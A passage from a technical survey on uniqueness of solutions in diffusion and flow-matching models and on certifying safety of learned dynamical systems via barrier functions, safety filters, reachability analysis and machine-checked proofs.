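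Implementations often skip the noise end as well. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the Singularities at the Endpoints of Time Intervals in Diffusion Models*, point out that a noise-predicting model divides by α, which is 0 at pure noise. The division gives 0/0, but the limit exists and equals the average of the data, so a network that predicts the picture directly can take the first step. Most programs instead start slightly later and still draw the starting state from a standard normal distribution. When Zhang and colleagues added noise up to that later time, a picture of a black dog on black had an average value of −0.14 and one of a white dog on white had an average of +0.28. Starting from an average of 0 pushes every picture towards medium brightness, and models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed to produce plain black or white backgrounds. Adding a network for the first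 step fixed this without retraining the original model.

Zhang and colleagues regard the singularity at the data end as inherent and harmless, because it directs the state to the right example. A sampler can use it by jumping to the predicted average m in its last step, as Euler's method does in the two-point example.

### Uniqueness for almost every start

A generator draws its starting state at random, so it can tolerate exceptional starts if they have probability zero. Ronald DiPerna and Pierre-Louis Lions built a theory for this in 1989, which Luigi Ambrosio later extended. A *regular Lagrangian flow* assigns a path to almost every start, under two conditions:

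- Each path satisfies the integral form of the equation.
- The flow never squeezes volume by more than a fixed factor, so the starts that end in any region have a total volume of at most that factor times the region's volume.

Under suitable conditions on the field, any two such flows agree from almost every starting state. The equations dq/dt = sign(p), dp/dt = 0 from the section on kinks are an example. Many solutions start from each state on the line p = 0, but the line has no area. Only one solution starts from any other state, and the flow slides regions sideways without changing their area. The leaky-bucket equation breaks the second condition because it squeezes an interval of starting levels into a point.

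The theory replaces the Lipschitz constant with weaker requirements. The derivatives of the field may be unbounded as long as their average size on each bounded region is finite. The field may grow at most roughly linearly, and its *divergence*, the sum of the slopes in each coordinate, must stay above some limit so that the flow doesn't compress volume too fast. Each bound may vary with time if its integral over time is finite. Cont proves that when the probability-flow equation meets these requirements, it has a unique regular Lagrangian flow, which reproduces the diffusion model's distribution at every time.

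The requirements can fail at the data end even for simple data. In Cont's counterexample, the data are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, and the equation runs from data to noise, with s the variance of the noise added so far. Just after the start, the velocity at a state x above 1 is about (x − 1)/(2s). Under this approximation, the distance from 1 grows as √s, so any such path traces back to 1 at s = 0. Cont proves that every solution of the exact equation begins strictly between −1 and 1, and these solutions spread out to fill the whole line. A regular Lagrangian flow requires a path from almost every starting point on the line, so none exists from s = 0, even though the distribution evolves in exactly one way. Generation isn't affected, because it runs the equation the other way and every noise sample ends inside the interval. The velocity blows up in the same way for any data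 confined to a bounded region, however smooth their density.

Mena, Kuchibhotla and Wasserman (2025) show in *Statistical Properties of Rectified Flow* that the flow-matching velocity field can be discontinuous even when noise and data both have infinitely smooth densities on a bounded region. Suppose both are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. At t = 0, the state 0 can be paired with any data point, so its average velocity is 1/2. At any time strictly between 0 and 1, a line from a noise point to a data point can pass through 0 only if both its ends are 0, so the velocity there is 0. The path that stays at 0 therefore satisfies the equation at all those times but not at t = 0, so it is a solution only in Carathéodory's sense. Mena and colleagues prove that solutions of this kind exist and are unique for almost every starting point, and that this is enough for the flow to turn the noise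 distribution into the data distribution.

### Uniqueness through noise

Adding random noise to a differential equation can make its solution unique. Starting from 0, dz/dt = sign(z) has infinitely many solutions. If we add small independent random changes to z at every moment, each sequence of changes gives exactly one path, because the noise moves z off 0 immediately and z spends zero total time there.

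Cont's theorem on diffusion processes concerns the distribution of states, not single paths. The distribution can evolve in only one way if the strength of the noise stays between two positive limits, the starting density is bounded, and the drift (the non-random part of the motion) meets a growth condition and a lower limit on its divergence. The drift needs no derivatives beyond its divergence, and the theorem places no conditions on the *score*, the gradient of the logarithm of the density. The velocity in the deterministic equation contains the score, so the theorem for that equation requires the score to have reasonably regular derivatives.

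The comparison is slightly unequal because the theorem covers the process that adds noise to data, and the motion of that process doesn't involve the score. A random generator running from noise to data does use the score and has the same growing velocities near the data end. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless found random sampling easier to analyse. Bounds for the deterministic sampler come from Grönwall's inequality and become useless if the network's Lipschitz constant grows near t = 1. The researchers avoid any Lipschitz condition on the network by adding fresh noise at each step and stopping at 1 − δ. Their bound on the distance between generated and real data shrinks as the number of examples n grows, with a main term of about n^(−1/d), where d is the effective dimension of the data rather than the number of pixels.

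### Pairing noise with data, and generating in one step

Standard flow matching pairs noise and data at random, which makes the paths curve. *Optimal transport* instead pairs them so that the average squared distance is as small as possible. In the two-point example, this sends every positive noise sample to 1 and every negative one to −1. The paths are then straight, and one Euler step gives the exact answer. But at t = 0 the ideal field is

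sign(x) − x,

which jumps at 0. This is the hard-max equation from the section on kinks, where a state at 0 can go either way. Optimal pairing has moved the jump from the end of generation to the beginning.

Exact optimal transport takes too much computation for large data sets, so programs draw k noise samples and k examples at a time and pair those optimally. This smooths the jump. With k = 2 in the two-point example, the average destination of a start x is Φ(x) − 1/2, where Φ(x) is the fraction of noise samples below x, so it rises smoothly from −1/2 to 1/2. Boïté and colleagues prove that for every finite k, with Gaussian noise and a finite data set, the ideal field has exactly one solution from each start before t = 1, whereas some other pairings give no well-posed flow. As k grows, the fraction of starts that end at a different example than under exact optimal transport falls at least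 as fast as 1/√k.

Larger batches are a poor substitute for more solver steps. In the two-point example, k must rise from 1 to 90 to cut the number of Euler steps from 25 to 10 without losing accuracy. On two sets of small photographs, larger batches improved FID mainly when the sampler took 10 steps. With 50 or 100 steps, very large batches made the pictures of house numbers worse. Batches of 8,192 also lengthened training by 55%.

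Tsimpos, Sharp and Marzouk (2026), in *One-Shot Generative Flows*, ask whether random pairing could give straight paths if other curves replaced the straight lines between noise and data. It can when noise and data are both Gaussian. For two standard Gaussians, adding extra noise of variance 2t(1 − t) to the straight line between each pair keeps the total variance at exactly 1, so the ideal velocity is zero and every path is trivially straight.

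When states are paired at random and the data lies in well-separated groups, no choice of curves between the paired states gives a flow with straight paths. Suppose the source and the target are the same distribution on a line, made up of two separate groups. Solutions on a line keep their order, so the flow must return each state to where it started. A straight path that ends where it started never moves, so the gap between the groups stays empty. But random pairing connects some states on the left to some on the right, and the curves between them have to cross the gap. Tsimpos and colleagues extend the result to higher dimensions and to different distributions that are each concentrated around well-separated places.

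They also show that uniqueness can fail if paths have two straight pieces. Suppose every path runs straight to 0 by t = 1/2 and then straight out to a data point. The velocity is −x/(1/2 − t) in the first half and x/(t − 1/2) in the second. From 0 at t = 1/2, the path C(t − 1/2) is a solution for every constant C, so the velocity does not determine where the state goes next. The flow also squeezes all volume into a point, so it is not a regular Lagrangian flow.

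### One latent code for each image

Running the probability-flow equation backwards from a picture gives a noise state called the picture's *latent code*. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2021) introduced the equation in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* and argued that this code is uniquely identifiable. With enough data and perfect training, a given picture's code depends only on the distribution of the data, because the process that adds noise has no learned parameters.

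This argument requires both that the training objective has a single best field and that this field has a single solution through each state. Rotating an isotropic Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so in two or more dimensions a model could rotate every code and still generate the same distribution. Only the shared noise schedule and random pairing rule this out, and a model trained with optimal-transport pairing will generally assign different codes.

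The argument also requires the flow to be invertible, and Cont shows that this takes stronger conditions than generation does. Running a flow in one direction requires a limit on how fast it compresses volume, while encoding a picture and decoding it again also requires a limit on how fast it expands volume. Both limits can fail at the data end. For example, if the data are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, a point outside that interval has no code.

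In the two-point example, every positive number is a code for 1 if the flow runs to the end. Stopping at t = 0.99 restores uniqueness, but the codes then depend mostly on the leftover noise:

| State at t = 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.28 |

All four states are versions of the same data point, with differences too small to see. The sign of the code identifies the data point, and its size records only the noise. Stopping later doesn't help, because at t = 0.999 differences of 0.001 lead to the same four codes. Real pictures are not isolated points, but the same thing happens in any direction in which the data hardly vary.

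Separately trained models agree to a considerable extent. Song and colleagues trained two networks with different architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that they gave the same picture similar codes. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. When the sets were small, each network reproduced its own training pictures, and the two turned the same noise into different faces. With about 100,000 pictures in each set, they turned the same noise into nearly identical new faces.

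The networks agree because they have learned nearly the same field, which takes enough data and probably also networks that smooth the ideal field in similar ways. Uniqueness of solutions can't explain the agreement, because the networks trained on small sets also have unique solutions but disagree. Uniqueness ensures only that each network, stopped before t = 1, assigns one code to each picture.

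## Proving safety properties of learned dynamics

A safety proof must cover every starting state in a given set, including exceptional ones with probability zero that don't matter in image generation. It has to show that no trajectory from the set ever enters a forbidden region, such as the positions in which a robot arm would hit a person. Simulation can't prove this, because the set usually contains infinitely many starting states.

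One approach is to find a *safe set* that contains every starting state and no forbidden one, and then prove that trajectories never leave it. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, distinguish two properties such a set can have. A set is *positively invariant* if every solution that starts in it stays in it, and *weakly positively invariant* if at least one solution from each point in the set stays in it. Safety requires every solution to stay in the set. If each point has only one solution, the two properties are equivalent, so proving the weaker one is enough.

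### Nagumo's boundary test

In 1942 Mitio Nagumo showed that one can test whether a set is invariant by checking only that the velocity at each boundary point does not point out of the set. For the set x ≥ 0 on a line, the only boundary point is 0, so the velocity there must not be negative.

The equation

dx/dt = −2√|x|

passes this test, because its velocity at 0 is 0. But x = −t² is a solution that starts at 0 and leaves the set immediately. The state can also stay at 0, so the set is only weakly invariant. This is the branching of the square-root equation again, with one branch leading out of the safe set. *A structure theorem for shape functions defined on submanifolds* (2016) gives Nagumo's classical theorem in the weak form, in which some trajectory from each start stays in the set for a while. If the field is globally Lipschitz, every trajectory stays for all future time.

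If the learned vector field is Lipschitz with constant L and doesn't point out of a closed set at any boundary point, trajectories that start in the set stay in it. To see why, suppose that a state lies a distance u outside the set, and let p be the nearest point of the set. The velocity at p doesn't point outwards, and the velocity at the state differs from it by at most L·u, so u grows at a rate of at most L·u. By Grönwall's inequality, if u starts at 0, it stays at 0. A one-sided Lipschitz condition is also enough, because the proof uses only the outward component of the velocity difference.

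The test is therefore sound for a neural ODE built from tanh or ReLU layers, but it can fail for a model that follows the negative gradient of a ReLU energy. For example, the energy −|z| gives dz/dt = sign(z). If the velocity at 0 is 0, the set z ≤ 0 passes the test, but a state that starts at 0 can still leave the set.

### Barrier functions

*Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) defines a *barrier certificate* as a function that is at most 0 on every reachable state and positive on every forbidden one. Checking this directly requires knowing the reachable states, so proofs instead use conditions on how the function changes along trajectories. Control engineers usually reverse the sign and describe the safe set as the states where a *barrier function* h(x) is at least 0.

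Nagumo's test requires dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, but it works only if the gradient of h is nonzero there. For example, if dx/dt = −1 and h = x³, then dh/dt = −3x² is 0 at the boundary x = 0, but the state still crosses it.

Konda and colleagues use a condition that must hold in the whole region where the equation is defined, including outside the safe set:

dh/dt ≥ −μ(h).

The prover chooses μ, a function of one variable. Along any trajectory that starts in the safe set, h can't fall below the lowest solution of dw/dt = −μ(w) from w(0) = 0. If that solution never becomes negative, neither does h. The proof needs f to be continuous but doesn't need unique solutions.

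Every Lipschitz μ with μ(0) ≤ 0 qualifies. If μ(0) = 0 and μ is positive just below 0, then μ qualifies only when the integral of 1/μ from −ε to 0 is infinite, which is Osgood's condition applied to the unsafe side. For dx/dt = −2√|x| with h = x, μ(w) has to be at least 2√|w|, so the integral is at most √ε, which is finite. No μ qualifies, so the method correctly does not certify the set.

Checking the condition only inside the safe set is not enough to prove safety. Konda and colleagues return to dx/dt = −1 with h = x³, and choose μ(w) = 3w^(2/3) for positive w and −3|w|^(2/3) for negative w. This μ meets the requirements, and the condition holds at every safe state, but the trajectory still leaves the safe set. The condition fails just outside the boundary. If it had held there too, the trajectory would not have left.

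### Safety filters that aren't Lipschitz

A *safety filter* applies a barrier function to a system with a control input u. Another controller, which may be a trained network, proposes an input, and the filter replaces it with the nearest input that satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose dx/dt = u, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and the condition is u ≥ −x. If the network always proposes u = −1, the filter leaves this input unchanged while x is above 1 and then uses u = −x, so the state approaches 0 without crossing it.

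Even if the network and the equation are Lipschitz, the filter may not be, because it solves an optimisation problem at every state and the solution can change abruptly as the state changes. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that a filter is locally Lipschitz if, at every state, some input strictly satisfies its barrier condition. This isn't sufficient when the filter has several constraints.

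Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, illustrate this with an example due to Robinson. It has two state variables, four inputs and four linear constraints that vary smoothly with the state. The smallest input that satisfies the constraints has a fourth component u4 equal to 0 when x2 ≤ 0, and equal to x2/x1 when x1 > 0 and x2 lies between 0 and x1²/2. Between the states (s, 0) and (s, s²/2), it changes by s/2 over a distance of s²/2, so its slope is 1/s, which has no upper limit near the origin. The equations

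dx1/dt = 1/2, dx2/dt = u4

have at least two solutions from the origin, (t/2, 0) and (t/2, t²/8). Now take x2 ≤ 0 as the safe set. The velocity on its boundary runs along the boundary, so Nagumo's test passes, but the solution (t/2, t²/8) leaves. Robinson's constraints don't come from a barrier condition for this set, so the example exposes a gap in the proof method without showing that any working filter has failed.

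Mestres and colleagues prove that a filter with a single input and smooth linear constraints is locally Lipschitz if some input satisfies every constraint strictly. With several inputs, their invariance theorem also requires the number of independent constraints in every subset to stay the same at nearby states. If no input satisfies every constraint strictly, the filter's output can be discontinuous. For example, minimising u²/2 − 2u subject to xu ≤ 0 gives u = 2 for x ≤ 0 and u = 0 for x > 0. With dx/dt = u, there is no ordinary solution starting from 0, because the state can neither stay at 0 nor move away from it.

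There are two ways to repair the argument. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that a continuous controller is enough if the barrier condition also holds in a neighbourhood outside the safe set. *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the input its own differential equation so the input can't change abruptly. This method still assumes that a Lipschitz auxiliary controller can always satisfy the constraints.

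A digital controller avoids branching trajectories by holding its input constant between readings of the state. If the system is Lipschitz for each fixed input, the trajectory is unique even when the controller jumps. However, the barrier condition is then guaranteed only at each reading, so a proof also has to cover the time in between.

### The box check

*Reachability analysis* covers all times by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach. If the set doesn't touch the forbidden region, the system is safe. The basic calculation uses the same integral as Picard iteration:

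1. Choose a step length h and guess a box B that may contain the solution from time 0 to h.
2. Find f(B), the range of velocities in the box.
3. Compute z0 + [0, h] f(B), which contains every position the state can reach within time h at those velocities.
4. If the result lies inside B, then B contains the solution for the whole step. If not, try a larger box or a shorter step.

Take dz/dt = 2 tanh z from 0.5, with h = 0.2 and B = [0.5, 0.9]. The velocities in B run from 0.924 to 1.433, so the result is

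0.5 + [0, 0.2] × [0.924, 1.433] = [0.5, 0.787].

This lies inside B, so the check succeeds. At the end of the step, the state must lie between 0.685 and 0.787. Its exact value is 0.715. The smaller guess B = [0.5, 0.7] fails because the result extends to 0.742.

The check works because Picard's operator maps every path inside B to a path inside B. Schauder's theorem then gives a solution inside B, and the Lipschitz condition ensures that there is no other. Without that condition, the check can pass even though some solutions leave B. For example, the right-hand side of dx/dt = −2√|x| is not Lipschitz near 0. If x starts at 0, a box containing only the point 0 passes the check, but the solution x = −t² leaves the box.

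If the result lies strictly inside B, the check is sound even without uniqueness. Until a solution reaches the boundary of B, its velocity lies in f(B), so its position stays within the result and can't reach the boundary. Enlarging the box in the tanh example to [0.4, 0.9] leaves the result at [0.5, 0.787], which is now strictly inside the box.

A successful check also rules out blow-up during the step. For dz/dt = z² with z(0) = 1, a box [1, b] passes for step size h only if 1 + hb² ≤ b, which requires h ≤ 0.25. The permitted steps shrink as the state grows, and they never reach the blow-up at t = 1.

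### Why the boxes widen

The next step must start from the whole interval in which the state may lie. If we repeat the tanh calculation with the smallest box that passes each time, the interval at t = 1 is [1.914, 2.197], even though the calculation began from a single point. The exact value is 2.058. Steps a tenth as long would make the interval roughly a tenth as wide but take ten times as much computation.

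Computed bounds must widen when neighbouring solutions separate, but box arithmetic widens them further, even for equations whose solutions converge. Under dz/dt = −z, the states from 0.9 to 1.1 move closer together, but the calculation allows the highest state to fall as slowly as the lowest. With steps of 0.1, the computed interval grows to at least 2.6 times its original width after one time unit, while the true range shrinks to 0.37 times its original width.

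In two or more dimensions, rotation causes another error, the *wrapping effect*. A rotated square doesn't fit in an upright box of the same size. If we rotate a square by 0.1 radians, enclose it in an upright square and repeat, the enclosure grows about 300-fold in one full turn. Shorter steps increase this growth, which approaches a factor of e^(2π), about 535.

*Taylor models* reduce both errors by storing a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus a small interval for the remaining error. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, give an example for dx/dt = x², with starting states z from 1 to 1.25 and a step of 1/8. The polynomial is z + z²t, and the guess is that the solution stays within 0.125 of it. Applying Picard's operator to every path in that band gives errors between −0.047 and 0.082, which confirms the guess. The polynomial records how the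 solution depends on z, so box arithmetic affects only the error interval. The error can still accumulate over many steps.

Taylor polynomials also become inaccurate on wide sets. A Taylor series converges only within the distance from its center to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For tanh(wz) around z = 0, that distance is π/(2w), or 0.079 for w = 20, and raising the polynomial's degree doesn't increase it. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses Chebyshev polynomials fitted to the whole interval. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the degree-10 Taylor enclosure was about 30 million times too wide, while the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times too wide.

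The program returns PROVEN or UNKNOWN, and UNKNOWN can mean either that the system is unsafe or that the enclosure is too wide. Its proofs cover a discrete-time map, such as a sequence of RK4 steps. A proof for the continuous flow must also bound the solver's error in each step and the states between steps.

### Verification tools in 2026

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a general verifier for neural networks that has supported neural ODEs since its previous major version. It also handles convolutional, recurrent and graph networks. Exact analysis can take time exponential in the number of neurons that can be either on or off within the input set. For networks too large for this, the verifier can instead sample inputs and give a probabilistic guarantee, which is weaker than a proof.

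*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a faster reachability tool for robots with learned dynamics or controllers. It restricts its polynomials to linear terms and a limited set of quadratic ones, so storage grows with the square of the number of state variables instead of the cube. This suits graphics processors, which can analyse many candidate plans at once. Shen and Chou tested it on systems with up to 72 dimensions and on a real robot that replanned as it pushed a T-shaped block. They also trained models with a penalty on the size of the reachable set, which makes the models easier to verify. The guarantee applies to the learned model under an assumed bound on the uncertainty, so it can fail on the real robot if the model's error exceeds that bound.

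### Machine-checked reachability proofs

Reachability programs are complicated, and a mistake in one can invalidate a safety proof. Earlier researchers verified particular algorithms, such as the solver Fabian Immler published in 2018 with an application to the Lorenz system. Qian and Platzer built the first proof checker for the output of other reachability tools. The tool supplies a certificate that lists the Taylor model for each step. The checker, written in the proof language Lean, confirms that every Picard check succeeds with some margin and that each step ends inside the next step's starting set. In place of Schauder's theorem, which their logic lacks, they use a rule that matches the argument about strict containment. The rule allows one to assume that a solution hasn't yet left a set when proving that it stays strictly inside.

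They extracted 17 certificates from three tools on standard benchmark problems. Lean proved all eight from Ariadne correct and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. The table shows four of the successful checks, run on a desktop computer:

| System | Variables | Steps | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 372 | 16 seconds |
| Two coupled Van der Pol oscillators | 4 | 1,427 | 7 minutes |
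| Laub–Loomis biochemical model, widest starting set | 7 | 329 | 10 minutes |
| Robertson chemical reaction, stiffest version | 3 | 134,888 | 31 minutes |

An enclosure can be correct even if its certificate is rejected, but Qian and Platzer also found wrong enclosures for dx/dt = x². In one case, Flow* returned SAFE although a trajectory exceeded the safety limit. The solver library behind JuliaReach gave an upper bound at t = 1/8 that was about 0.0000018 below the true solution. Even errors this small invalidate a proof.

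The checker accepts only polynomial vector fields, so it could handle learned polynomial models such as those from SILAS, but not tanh or ReLU networks.

### How hard the general problem is

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that no tool can solve every verification problem of this kind. They studied ReLU networks with four neurons per layer whose output becomes their next input. The question is whether some starting state in one region reaches another region within T rounds. The answer depends on the time bound:

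- If the problem statement must be at least as long as T, the question is NP-complete, as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.
- If the statement gives T in binary, a few extra digits allow vastly more rounds, and the question is NEXP-complete. No algorithm can answer it in polynomial time.
- With no time bound, the question is undecidable, so no program can answer every case correctly.

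The proof makes a network act as a computer. Two coordinates store the computer's memory as base-4 numbers that use only the digits 1 and 3. This leaves gaps between numbers with different first digits, so a continuous function can read the digit. The third coordinate is working space. The starting region also contains states that don't encode any memory, so the fourth coordinate permanently flags a state once the computation reads an invalid digit.

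Bournez and colleagues extend all three results to neural ODEs in five dimensions whose fields are time-varying, Lipschitz and piecewise affine (made of linear pieces). Their results apply to the discretised trajectory that Lie–Trotter splitting, a numerical method, produces with steps of length 1. The exact flow also exists and is unique, but it need not pass through the same states. Whether the exact flow of such a field can simulate any computer is an open question.

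Euler's method leads to the same difficulty more directly. If N is the hard four-dimensional network, one Euler step of length 1 for

dz/dt = N(z) − z

takes z to exactly N(z). The hardness therefore comes from repeating a coarse step many times. For the exact flow of a Lipschitz field over a fixed time, a program can in principle compute enclosures of any accuracy from a closed, bounded set of starts. It can therefore eventually confirm any safety property that holds with some margin, though the cost may be enormous.

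The hard cases for verification are networks designed to act as computers, and Bournez and colleagues suggest that restricting the dynamics could make verification tractable. One candidate restriction is contraction, which means that the distance between any two solutions always shrinks. Every trajectory that starts within a given distance of an accurately computed one then stays within that distance.
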